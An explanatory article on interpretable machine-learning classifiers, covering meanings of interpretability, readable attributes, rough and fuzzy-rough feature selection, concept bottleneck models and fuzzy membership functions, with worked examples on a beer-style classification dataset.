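# Interpretable classifiers built from human-readable attributes and fuzzy rules

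## What it means for a classifier to be interpretable

A classifier is a function, learned from examples, that assigns a case to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants by their chance of repaying, and hospitals use them to sort patients by risk. A classifier's input is a list of the case's attributes (often called "features"), such as age, blood pressure or colour. Some of the most accurate classifiers combine their attributes through so many calculations that nobody can follow how they assign a case to a class. An interpretable classifier is, roughly, one that people can follow. One way to build one is to use only a few attributes with familiar names and write the decisions as if-then rules. Fuzzy rules also state their conditions in ordinary words, such as "amber" or "low", which can apply to a case to a degree.

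Sorting beers into styles is a small example. Castellano, Castiello and Fanelli (2017) used this task in *The FISDeT software* to demonstrate a program for writing fuzzy rules, and several later studies have reused it. The data cover 400 beers in eight styles: Blanche, Lager, Pilsner, IPA, Stout, Barleywine, Porter and Belgian Strong Ale. Each beer is described by its colour on the Standard Reference Method scale, which here runs from 0 (palest) to 45 (blackest), its bitterness in International Bittering Units, and its strength in alcohol by volume. Experts have also divided each scale into named ranges, which for colour are pale, straw, amber, brown and black. In *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, Fernández, Gámez and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on these named ranges and found that straw and amber colour and medium-high bitterness mattered most for IPA.

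Colour, bitterness and strength are human-readable attributes because a drinker understands their names without explanation. Their numerical values are harder to understand, since few drinkers know what a colour of 28 looks like, although nearly all know what "brown" means.

*Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees* (Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) applies two classifiers to a beer with a colour of 28, a bitterness of 39 and a strength of 8.9 per cent. One classifier is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The beer's colour is at least 19.5, its strength is at least 8 per cent, and its colour is also at least 25, so the tree classifies it as a Belgian Strong Ale. This branch of the tree can be written as a crisp rule, an if-then rule whose conditions are either true or false: if the colour is at least 25 and the strength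 is at least 8 per cent, the beer is a Belgian Strong Ale. A classifier's rules together make up its rule base.

### Four meanings of one word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call their models interpretable without explaining what they mean, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark comparison of readable models, still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept". For rule-based classifiers, four uses of the word need to be distinguished.

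In the plainest sense, a classifier is interpretable if a person can read it and put the meaning of each attribute, threshold and rule into words. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton calls this property decomposability, and notes that it rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs.

Some writers call a classifier interpretable if a person, given the model and a record, can work through every calculation by hand in reasonable time and arrive at the class the computer would give. This is called simulatability. It depends on the size of the model and sometimes on the input. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a decision tree that needs 17 elementary operations for an input that stops at depth 5 and 32 for one that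 reaches depth 10.

Slack and colleagues treat the ability to say what would change the output as a separate property, which they call "what if" local explainability. It requires a person who knows the output for one case to work out the output for a slightly different one. Their motivating example is a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a computer model. The lawyer may want to recompute the score to catch errors, and to argue about how much it would change if some detail of the client's record were different. For the beer above, Stepin and colleagues generate the corresponding statement: "It would have been Stout if strength were standard".

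Finally, a person may be able to check the model against knowledge of the domain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the learning programs produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away people in serious danger. Because the rule was readable, it was easy to recognise and delete. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers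 knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell which other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

These abilities often go together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but a rule can allow some without the others. If the crisp beer rule loses its names, as happens when a company releases data with anonymous columns, it becomes "if column 1 is at least 25 and column 3 is at least 0.08, the class is 8." Anyone can still apply this rule to a record and say that a lower number in either column could stop it from applying, but no brewer can say whether it makes sense. Slack and colleagues deliberately created much the same separation in their experiment. They trained their models on synthetic data so that none of their 1,000 participants could use subject knowledge when predicting outputs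 by hand or answering what-if questions.

The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built is a sum of 56 terms, 46 for single attributes and 10 for pairs, and each term is a graph of how the risk rises or falls. A doctor can look at the asthma term, see that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk, and set it to zero. But working out a patient's risk by hand would be tedious, because it means reading 56 graphs and adding up the results.

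Lipton argues that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", because an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) describe models with hundreds of rules and complex conditions, which people can understand in principle but not in practice.

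The audience also matters. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define explainability relative to an audience, because what is clear to an engineer may not be clear to a patient. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that interpretability differs too much between domains to have an all-purpose definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues instead that once the premises are fixed, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that researchers can establish by analysis or measurement, without a user study. These positions are perhaps closer than they sound. Anyone can count the rules and conditions in a rule base without consulting a user, but one of the premises is whether "medium-high bitterness" means anything to the user, and researchers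 have to ask users to establish that.

### Readable models and added explanations

A designer can keep an unreadable model unchanged and add an explanation afterwards, instead of building a readable model. Researchers call such explanations post hoc. A common kind is the surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate the unreadable one.

The beer task has an example close to this. *Explainable AI Beer Style Classifier* (Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues, 2018) uses a random forest to choose the style. A random forest pools the outputs of many decision trees, and people can hardly follow the combination even if they can read each tree. A separate single tree provides the explanation, but only when it picks the same style as the forest. Otherwise the user is told that no explanation is available, which happened for 1.5 per cent of the beers. The single tree is not strictly a surrogate, because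 it was trained on the beers and not on the forest's outputs, but the user still reads an explanation from a model that did not make the choice. The combination classified 96.25 per cent of the 400 beers correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the forest alone and 94.75 per cent for the single tree alone, a modest gain of six beers over the single tree.

Rudin argues that when the attributes are meaningful, complicated and simple classifiers often perform about equally well, and that people should use the readable kind for high-stakes decisions. Her main objection to explanations added to a model afterwards is that they must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equal to that model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those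 are. This objection is strongest against a surrogate for a whole model, because an account of one decision can be incomplete without being wrong.

Her other objection is more fundamental because it applies even when the surrogate's outputs match the model's. For example, a model might use age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In the data that Rudin worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that some people will be arrested because they are black. That rule would give a false account of how the model reaches its predictions. Adilova and colleagues write that a surrogate of this kind demonstrates "alternative ways to come to the same or similar predictions".

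### Faithful and convincing explanations

The rule about race lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it states what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real basis of a prediction about a defendant.

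An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks parts of a text as the reasons for its output, choosing random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would put more trust in the answers with sensible-looking marks and so make better decisions, although the marks have nothing to do with how the model works.

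Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it, so the problem may arise even for a readable model. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that some researchers took for a readable record of the model's reasons until later work cast doubt on that interpretation. Rudin comes close to ruling the problem out when she writes that readable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

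The complete rule base computes the decision, so a printout of it is about as faithful as an explanation can be. But users usually see a sentence made from the rules, and that sentence can be wrong, as the crisp beer tree shows. The tree contains only numbers, so Stepin and colleagues have to add words afterwards, choosing the word whose range best overlaps with the range in the rule. The last colour test on the branch for Belgian Strong Ale accepts values from 25 to 45. The best match is "black", which starts at 29 in the experts' terms, so the explanation reads "color is black and strength is high". A beer with a colour of 28 also passes the colour test, but it is brown by the same experts' terms. The explanation therefore misdescribes that beer and would lead a drinker to think that no brown beer could pass the test.

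Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any simplification loses something. There is still no agreed way to measure that degree. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Few attributes, and words that hold to a degree

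One proposal is to aim for all four abilities, along with faithfulness, when designing the classifier. The designer uses only a few human-readable attributes and writes the conditions in words from the start, so nobody has to fit words to numbers later. A word may apply to a case only to some degree.

The idea behind such words is the fuzzy set, which Zadeh introduced in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). A thing is either in an ordinary set or outside it, but it can belong partly to a fuzzy set, with a membership degree between 0 and 1. Zadeh pointed out that many of the classes people think with, such as tall men, have no sharp criterion for membership, and that even "animal" is doubtful for starfish or bacteria. In a later note, he informally described a fuzzy set as "a class with unsharp boundaries". A membership degree expresses how well a word fits, not a probability. In the beer example, anyone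 can measure the colour, and the uncertainty is about how well "brown" describes it rather than about chance.

A linguistic term is a word whose meaning is defined by a fuzzy set. Beers with colour values of 28.9 and 29.1 can then both be about half "brown" and half "black", because membership in "brown" falls gradually as membership in "black" rises. If "brown" instead covered exactly the values from 19 to 29, the first beer would be brown and the second black, though no drinker could tell them apart.

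A fuzzy rule is an if-then rule with linguistic terms as its conditions. Each condition can hold to a degree, so a case can match a rule to a degree and can match several rules at once. In the fuzzy classifier of Stepin and colleagues, the beer with a colour of 28 matches the rule "if colour is brown and strength is high, the class is Belgian Strong Ale" to degree 0.6. It matches a neighbouring rule, which has "very high" in place of "high", to degree 0.4. In the simplest scheme, the best-matching rule determines the class, and the explanation repeats the words of that rule, brown colour and high strength.

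Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, observe that fuzzy systems researchers worked on interpretability for many years before the recent wave of interest in it. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar (2015), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, base their case for the fuzzy approach on the fact that people reason in words. In their view, a model is comprehensible when the fuzzy set behind a word and the reader's concept of that word pick out similar things, a match they call cointension. They appeal to a postulate of Michalski, a machine-learning researcher, that the results of computer learning should resemble the descriptions a human expert would give after observing the same things. They expect such a model to let experts compare the learned rules with their own knowledge and add to them, let users explore the model and alter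 it by editing a rule or redefining a word, and let anyone use common sense to notice where misleading data have produced nonsense. They rank trust as the greatest benefit, because people who can follow how a model reaches its conclusions have grounds for relying on it, above all in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a human expert answers for the decision. They add that these benefits depend on the designer taking care over the words and the rules, since fuzzy sets alone do not guarantee interpretability, and learning programs designed only for accuracy often produce fuzzy rules that nobody can understand.

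## Choosing a small set of attributes that people can read

Every condition in a rule refers to an attribute, so readable rules need readable attributes. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a project with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A computer model helps them by providing a risk score from 1 to 20. The model is a simple weighted sum, but it has more than 400 attributes. When the researchers showed the social workers how much each attribute contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the attributes rather than the model or the type of explanation, even though people had selected the attributes by hand and described them in plain English.

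### What makes an attribute readable

Zytek and colleagues think the term "interpretable feature" is too vague, and they divide it into several properties. An attribute is readable if its name uses only words and codes the user knows. "Age" and "cm" are readable, but "M_miss_DOB" is not until someone rewrites it as "mother is missing date of birth".

A readable name can still be awkward. Zytek and colleagues call an attribute human-worded if its description is the one that users find most natural. Many learning programs accept only numbers, so developers often replace an attribute that has several possible values with true-or-false columns, one for each value. This one-hot encoding turns "gender: male" into "gender is male: TRUE". In the child-welfare tool, it produced the line "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The encoded wording confused the social workers, so the researchers changed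 their displays to show "gender: male" again. The social workers also preferred "the child has no siblings" to a statement about siblings marked false.

An attribute is understandable if it refers to something in the world that the user can reason about. Anyone who remembers logarithms can read "the logarithm of humidity", but few people could say whether a value of 3.9 is high. An attribute is meaningful if users have reason to believe that it is related to the outcome. One child-welfare expert noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had considerably lowered a risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The expert understood the attribute but not why it lowered the score. Rewording can fix an awkward name, but it would not have helped here. Zytek and colleagues think that designers can get meaningful attributes only by selecting them carefully.

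An attribute's values should be chosen as carefully as its name. The social workers relied on age groups that follow child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. A program that divides a scale into equal parts will instead produce ranges such as 2,525 to 3,192 metres for forest elevation, where an ecologist would speak of foothills and alpine zones.

Users can differ in how much detail they need. The social workers had too many numbers to read, so Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up the referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Clinicians who used a model to predict complications after heart surgery found averages less useful than the original recordings of a patient's pulse. Researchers have rarely measured how interpretable features are to users. Of 106 papers in the review by Zytek and colleagues that mention interpretable features, 30 gave some definition and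 only one had measured interpretability in a user study.

### Selecting attributes or combining them

A designer can shorten a long list of attributes by dropping some or by combining many into a few new ones. The best-known way to combine them is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the attributes with weighted sums, chosen so that the first few preserve as much of the variation between cases as possible. For the beers, one such sum might be 0.6 times the colour plus 0.5 times the bitterness plus 0.6 times the strength, with all three on a common scale. A drinker understands each part but has no word for the total, and a brewer could not check a rule based on the total against experience. Zytek and colleagues consider such attributes unreadable unless users can see which original attributes went into them.

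Selection avoids this problem because the selected attributes keep their original meaning, as Jensen and Shen (2009) point out in *New Approaches to Fuzzy-Rough Feature Selection*. It need not perform worse, either. In *Selecting Informative Features with Fuzzy-Rough Sets*, Shen and Jensen (2004) found that their selection method did better than one based on PCA for monitoring complex systems.

Some combinations of attributes are readable. Zytek and colleagues describe a "participation" attribute that experts built from hours of video watched and homework attempted. The experts were looking for a formula to fit a word that teachers of online courses already used, whereas a combination produced by PCA still needs a name.

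### Which attributes determine the class

A program that selects attributes needs a way to score each possible subset. Rough set theory, which the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak developed, offers a score that is easy to work out by hand. Take a subset B of the attributes and group together all cases that have the same values on every attribute in B. If everything in a group belongs to one class, the attributes in B determine the class of those cases. If a group contains two classes, B cannot tell them apart. The positive region, POS(B), is the set of cases in the unmixed groups, and the dependency degree is their share of all cases U:

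γ(B) = |POS(B)| / |U|

Here is a made-up table of six beers.

| Beer | Colour | Bitterness | Strength | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amber | high | standard | IPA |
| 2 | amber | high | high | IPA |
| 3 | amber | low | standard | Lager |
| 4 | straw | low | standard | Lager |
| 5 | black | high | standard | Stout |
| 6 | black | low | high | Stout |

Colour alone puts beers 1, 2 and 3 in the amber group, which mixes IPA with Lager. The straw group contains only beer 4, and the black group contains beers 5 and 6, both Stouts. Colour therefore determines the style of beers 4, 5 and 6, so its dependency degree is 3/6. The same procedure gives a score for every other subset of attributes.

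| Attributes | Beers whose style they determine | γ |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 4, 5, 6 | 3/6 |
| bitterness | none | 0/6 |
| strength | none | 0/6 |
| colour and strength | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4/6 |
| bitterness and strength | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4/6 |
| colour and bitterness | all | 6/6 |
| all three | all | 6/6 |

Colour and bitterness together have the same dependency degree as all three attributes, so strength is unnecessary in this table. Removing either colour or bitterness lowers the degree. A subset is called a reduct if it has the same dependency degree as the full set and removing any of its attributes would lower that degree. Bitterness is necessary even though it determines nothing on its own, so a designer who scored attributes one at a time would have discarded it.

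Trying every subset soon becomes impractical, since 24 attributes have nearly 17 million subsets. Jensen and Shen describe a shortcut called QuickReduct. It starts with no attributes and keeps adding the one that raises the dependency degree most, until the degree equals that of the full set. On the six beers, it picks colour first and then bitterness. QuickReduct can miss the smallest reduct, because the best first choice may not belong to that reduct.

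A table can also have several reducts. Jensen and Shen give an example with eight cases and four attributes, a to d, in which {b, d} and {c, d} are both reducts. Nothing in the data favors either pair, so the designer can choose the one with the more familiar names.

The dependency degree is very sensitive to errors, because a single exception stops a whole group of records with the same attribute values from counting as determined. Suppose someone adds a seventh beer to the table, with the same values as beer 1 but the label Lager. Colour and bitterness now determine only four of the seven styles. Adding strength separates beer 2 from the mislabelled record and raises the number to five, so the only reduct consists of all three attributes, and the rules become longer. Jensen and Shen acknowledge that the theory assumes the data accurately represent the world.

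### From equal values to similar values

The table works because its entries are words. If they were exact measurements, hardly any two beers would have the same colour, so nearly every beer would form its own group. Colour alone would then score close to 1, yet be almost useless for classifying new beers. One remedy is to convert the numbers into words first, but then two beers on either side of a boundary count as completely different, however close their measurements. Fuzzy-rough selection measures how similar two values are instead of checking whether they are equal.

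Bollaert, Palangetić and colleagues (2024), in *FRRI*, rescale each attribute a so that its lowest value in the data is 0 and its highest is 1. The similarity of two cases u and v is then

R(u, v) = 1 − |a(u) − a(v)|

When there are several attributes, another formula combines their similarities. The simplest one takes the lowest, so the overall similarity of two beers is their similarity on the attribute where they differ most.

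The positive region becomes a fuzzy set, to which a case belongs to the extent that all cases similar to it have the same class. The degree to which a case u certainly belongs to a class A is the minimum, over all cases v, of I(R(u, v), A(v)). Here R(u, v) is the similarity between u and v, A(v) is 1 if v belongs to A and 0 if it does not, and I is a fuzzy version of "if v is similar to u, then v is in A". A common choice is I(x, y) = max(1 − x, y). Cases in A then have no effect on the minimum, and the formula reduces to 1 minus the similarity between u and the most similar case of any other class.

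On a colour scale from 0 to 45, a Stout at 28.9 and a Belgian Strong Ale at 29.1 have a similarity of 0.996, so on colour alone each belongs to the positive region to a degree of at most 0.004. With rough sets applied to the exact numbers, both would belong fully. If their bitterness differs by 40 per cent of the range, adding that attribute lowers their similarity to 0.6 and raises the limit on each beer's membership to 0.4. *GBFRS* (2025) defines the fuzzy dependency degree as the sum of these memberships divided by the number of cases.

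The search can then proceed one attribute at a time, as before. But the fuzzy degree seldom reaches 1, because some beer of another style is nearly always nearby, so the target has to be the degree of the full set of attributes or something close to it. The designer decides how close, and can get fewer attributes by accepting a larger loss.

### One subset for the model, or one for each rule

A reduct is a single subset of attributes for the whole model. *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (2024), for example, reduces the attributes once and then looks for the best short logical formula that uses the remaining ones. But different classes may need different attributes. In the table of six beers, the rule for Stout needs only colour ("if the colour is black, the beer is a Stout"), while the rule for IPA needs both colour and bitterness.

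Bollaert and colleagues' algorithm shortens each rule separately. It turns every training case into a rule with one condition per attribute, then drops conditions one by one as long as this doesn't make the rule worse at separating its case from the other classes. Finally, it keeps the smallest set of shortened rules that covers all the training cases.

Krishnamurthy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Interpreting Machine Learning CAD Decisions*, select attributes both for the whole model and for each rule. They look for places in an electronic circuit where faults are hard to detect, and describe each place by 36 attributes. A search first reduces this set for the whole model, and each rule then uses a selection of the attributes that remain. They report accuracy of up to 95 per cent, counting only the places where the classifier was confident. Some conditions can use a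 weighted sum of several attributes, which is harder to read than a single attribute. This is a milder form of the problem with PCA.

Separate subsets make each rule shorter, but someone checking the whole rule base still has to understand every attribute in it. This approach suits someone who wants to understand one decision. *Context-aware feature selection and classification* gives the example of loan officers, who may judge one application by income and credit score and another by missed payments. Some explanation methods go further and look for the attributes that suffice for a single decision.

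### Asking people which attributes they understand

All of these methods choose attributes by what they contribute to the classification, so a reduct may well consist of codes that nobody understands. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, also used people's ratings of understandability to select attributes. They used two public datasets. One has 19 attributes of 7,043 telephone and internet customers, some of whom switched to another company. The other has 24 bodily measurements and personal details of 55,692 people, and the task is to identify who smokes.

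The researchers recruited members of the public online in August 2026 and asked each of them to rate about half of the attributes in one dataset. Participants responded to eight statements, such as "I know what this feature measures," on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each attribute received between 22 and 37 ratings, and its score is the average. The scores covered a narrow range, from 3.52 to 4.52 for the customer data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the medical data. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that some participants overstated how much they understood.

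The questionnaire also mixes two of the properties that Zytek and colleagues separate. Five statements are about understanding the attribute, and the other three are about whether it is important for the outcome, whether the model should use it, and whether its influence is fair. A person who knows exactly what "gender" means but objects to its use would lower its score.

The researchers selected attributes in two steps, first for accuracy and then for understandability, instead of weighing both in one formula. They ranked the attributes by their usefulness to a random forest and kept those before the point where usefulness levelled off, which left nine for the customer data and eight for the medical data. From these they took the five with the highest understandability scores. For comparison, they also took the five most useful attributes regardless of their understandability scores. On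 the medical data, the comparison set was gamma-GTP (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender and haemoglobin. The understandable set had age and weight in place of gamma-GTP and serum creatinine.

Rossberg and colleagues then trained a random forest on each set. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, averaged over all classes.

| | Customers: understandable five | Customers: most useful five | Medical: understandable five | Medical: most useful five |
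|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean understandability | 4.16 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.54 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 75.25 | 75.35 | 75.54 | 75.40 |

Choosing the more understandable attributes therefore barely reduced performance. Cutting the list to five lowered performance on the medical data but not on the customer data, where a random forest with all the attributes and standard settings averaged 73.3 per cent. On the medical data, the random forest averaged 83.1 per cent, about 7.5 points more than either set of five. About 71 per cent of the people it labelled as smokers were smokers, compared with about 56 per cent for the smaller models. The study supports the claim that readable attributes can replace obscure ones with little loss of performance, but not the claim that five attributes are always enough.

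To test the effect on users, the researchers generated sentences that explain individual predictions. A typical explanation is that a customer is expected to leave because of a month-to-month contract, fibre-optic internet, a lack of technical support and above-average monthly charges. In one experiment, 59 people rated such explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations based on the understandable sets scored 1.03 points higher on the customer data and 0.08 points higher on the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the other experiment, 60 people saw two explanations of the same prediction and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one based on the understandable set 185 out of 300 times for the customer data and 200 out of 300 for the medical data, clearly more often than chance.

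Direct comparison is the more sensitive test, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that the benefit is small. The two sets also shared two or three of their five attributes, which left limited room for a difference. Participants only said which explanation they understood better. Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether participants could use the explanations to work anything out, and they leave that for later research.

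### Readable attributes for images and text

A photograph contains only the colour values of its pixels, not named attributes such as "bitterness". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model to supply such attributes. A neural network first scores the image from 0 to 1 on each of a list of named concepts, such as "yellow beak" for birds. A second, usually simpler classifier then picks the species from those scores alone. The scores fit easily into fuzzy rules. For example, the rule learner FLARE, in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), treats a concept with score c as true to degree c and false to degree 1 − c.

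Training such a network normally requires someone to label thousands of images with every concept. Many newer systems avoid this by using CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the image. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) starts with a set of phrases, measures how similar each image is to each phrase, and rescales the results so that the lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It combines these scores with Choquet integrals, a kind of weighted average that can also give weight to groups of concepts. Because of the rescaling, one training image would score 1 for "yellow beak" even if none of them showed a yellow beak. A score of 0.9 means only that the image is near the top of the range for that phrase, even though it looks like a membership degree.

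Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use examples instead of phrases. They divide each image of the inside of the digestive tract into 196 patches, and an existing neural network converts each patch into 384 numbers that people can't interpret. The researchers group similar patches and take a typical one from each group as a prototype of normal or abnormal tissue. They then measure how similar a new patch is to each prototype and express the result as "low", "medium" or "high", with a fuzzy set for each word. A rule might classify a patch as abnormal if its similarity is high to a certain abnormal prototype and low to a certain normal one. For one dataset, the rule base has 35 rules, each with at most six conditions.

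The fuzzy rules lost less accuracy relative to standard classifiers when the underlying network was trained on medical images than when it was trained on everyday photographs. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis measured how often a classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. With the medical network, the rules scored 0.80 on one dataset, against 0.83 for two standard classifiers that used the same numbers, and all three scored 0.99 on another. With the photograph network, the rules scored 0.78 against 0.84 on the first dataset, and 0.94 against 0.99 for the better standard classifier on the second. Adding prototypes raised the score without lengthening the rules. However, a doctor who reads "high similarity" next to a picture of tissue still has to work out what the two patches have in common, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis have not yet tested the rules with clinicians.

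For text, a designer can have a language model generate the attributes, as *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024) did with scientific abstracts and other documents. In *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026) started with readable attributes and tried to explain CLIP's embeddings with them. They scored each text for positivity, negativity, subjectivity and polarity, and turned the scores into "low", "medium" and "high". They also grouped the texts into three or four clusters by their CLIP embeddings, then used fuzzy rules to predict each text's cluster from its sentiment.

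This worked moderately well on 51 comments by stroke patients about their rehabilitation, where the average accuracy was between 64 and 70 per cent depending on the settings. On film reviews it was 36 per cent, and a much more powerful classifier reached only 40 per cent with the same attributes. The main problem was therefore the attributes. Four sentiment scores contain little information about how CLIP arranges film reviews, and no choice of rules could have made up for that.

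### Whether the name fits the attribute

A laboratory can measure a beer's bitterness, so the attribute's name reliably describes what its value measures. A concept score is less reliable because it comes from a neural network, which may have learned to produce any number that helps the final classifier. Leakage occurs when concept scores contain information about the class that the true concept labels do not. In an example from *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the scores for "athletic performance" fell into separate groups early in training according to the class that the model predicted. A rule with the condition "athletic performance is high" would then have been nearly circular, since the score partly encoded the answer. Penalizing leakage during training reduced the separation with little loss of accuracy.

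The same work notes that one cause of leakage is a final classifier that is too limited for the task, since the network compensates by packing extra information into the concept scores. This is a concern for short fuzzy rules, because a few short rules are a limited classifier by design. Training the concept network first and keeping it fixed while learning the rules presumably reduces the risk.

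*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. In the first, the researchers shuffle the concepts and retrain the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 per cent for a task with ten classes. In the second, they replace the model's concept scores with the correct values. Correct values should not lower accuracy, so a drop means that the model was relying on something other than the concepts. Their own model passed both tests.

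The second test needs correct values, which systems that start with phrases often lack. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) collects 25 phrases for each class and uses CLIP to filter out those with too little visual relevance. If a class still has fewer than 25 after the filtered rounds, the program fills the remaining places without the filter, so some phrases may not refer to anything visible in the images. The prototypes of Vasilakakis and Iakovidis have a similar weakness in the classification tasks. Every patch of an abnormal image counts as abnormal there, including patches of healthy tissue, so a prototype labeled "abnormal" may show nothing wrong.

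People can misunderstand why an attribute matters even when it measures exactly what its name suggests, as they could have done with the record of asthma in the pneumonia project. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examines a milder case from product reviews, in which the word "problems" predicted a favourable review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. In a study with 300 participants, people quickly accepted that the association was real when they saw figures on how often the word occurred in favourable and unfavourable reviews. They understood the reason better when they saw example reviews, and especially the typical phrases around the word.

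## How fuzzy rules turn numbers into words and reach a decision

After a designer chooses readable attributes, a fuzzy classifier turns their values into words. The designer gives each word a membership function, which assigns a membership degree to every possible measurement. The classifier then calculates how well the words in each rule fit the case and chooses a class. A person can work through these steps by hand for a single beer.

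### From a measurement to a word

The most common membership function is a trapezoid with four corners, a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. The membership degree of a measurement x is

| Position of x | Membership degree |
|---|---|
| below a or above d | 0 |
| between a and b | (x − a) / (b − a) |
| between b and c | 1 |
| between c and d | (d − x) / (d − c) |

The word applies fully between b and c, and the degree to which it applies falls to zero in a straight line on either side. If b and c are equal, the trapezoid becomes a triangle, which needs only three numbers. Some systems use bell-shaped curves instead. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025), which presents a program for learning short rules, uses trapezoids because people find straight lines easier to understand.

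The beer classifier of Fernández and colleagues uses triangles that experts defined. These are the start, peak and end of each term for colour and bitterness:

| Colour | | Bitterness | |
|---|---|---|---|
| pale | (0, 0, 5.25) | low | (7, 7, 26.75) |
| straw | (0, 5.25, 13.25) | low-medium | (7, 26.75, 40) |
| amber | (5.25, 13.25, 24) | medium-high | (26.75, 40, 250) |
| brown | (13.25, 24, 45) | high | (40, 250, 250) |
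| black | (24, 45, 45) | | |

Take a beer with a colour of 10 and a bitterness of 35. Its colour lies on the falling side of "straw" and the rising side of "amber":

straw = (13.25 − 10) / (13.25 − 5.25) = 0.41

amber = (10 − 5.25) / (13.25 − 5.25) = 0.59

Its bitterness lies between the peaks of "low-medium" and "medium-high":

low-medium = (40 − 35) / (40 − 26.75) = 0.38

medium-high = (35 − 26.75) / (40 − 26.75) = 0.62

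All the other terms have a degree of 0. The two colour degrees add up to 1, and so do the two bitterness degrees. This happens at every value because the terms for each attribute form a strong fuzzy partition. If A₁ to Aₙ are the terms, the condition is

A₁(x) + A₂(x) + … + Aₙ(x) = 1 for every x

With triangles, the designer can satisfy this condition by starting each term at the previous term's peak and ending it at the next term's peak. With trapezoids, one term has to fall over exactly the stretch where the next one rises (Casalino, Castellano and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of fuzziness in fuzzy rule-based classifiers defined by strong fuzzy partitions*). Neighbouring terms then cross at a degree of 0.5. "Straw" and "amber" cross at 9.25, so a beer with a colour of 10 is slightly more amber than straw.

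A strong partition is also quick to write down and read. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) notes that a measurement can belong to at most two terms, and that when the terms are triangular, their peaks determine the rest of their shape. The five peak values therefore define all the colour words.

Checking this condition can also reveal mistakes. Among the published terms for strength, "high" runs from 6 to 13.6 per cent alcohol and peaks at 7.875, while "very high" has its start, peak and end at (7.875, 7.875, 13.6). Both terms peak at 7.875, where their degrees would add up to 2 instead of 1. This is presumably a misprint, and "very high" should peak at 13.6.

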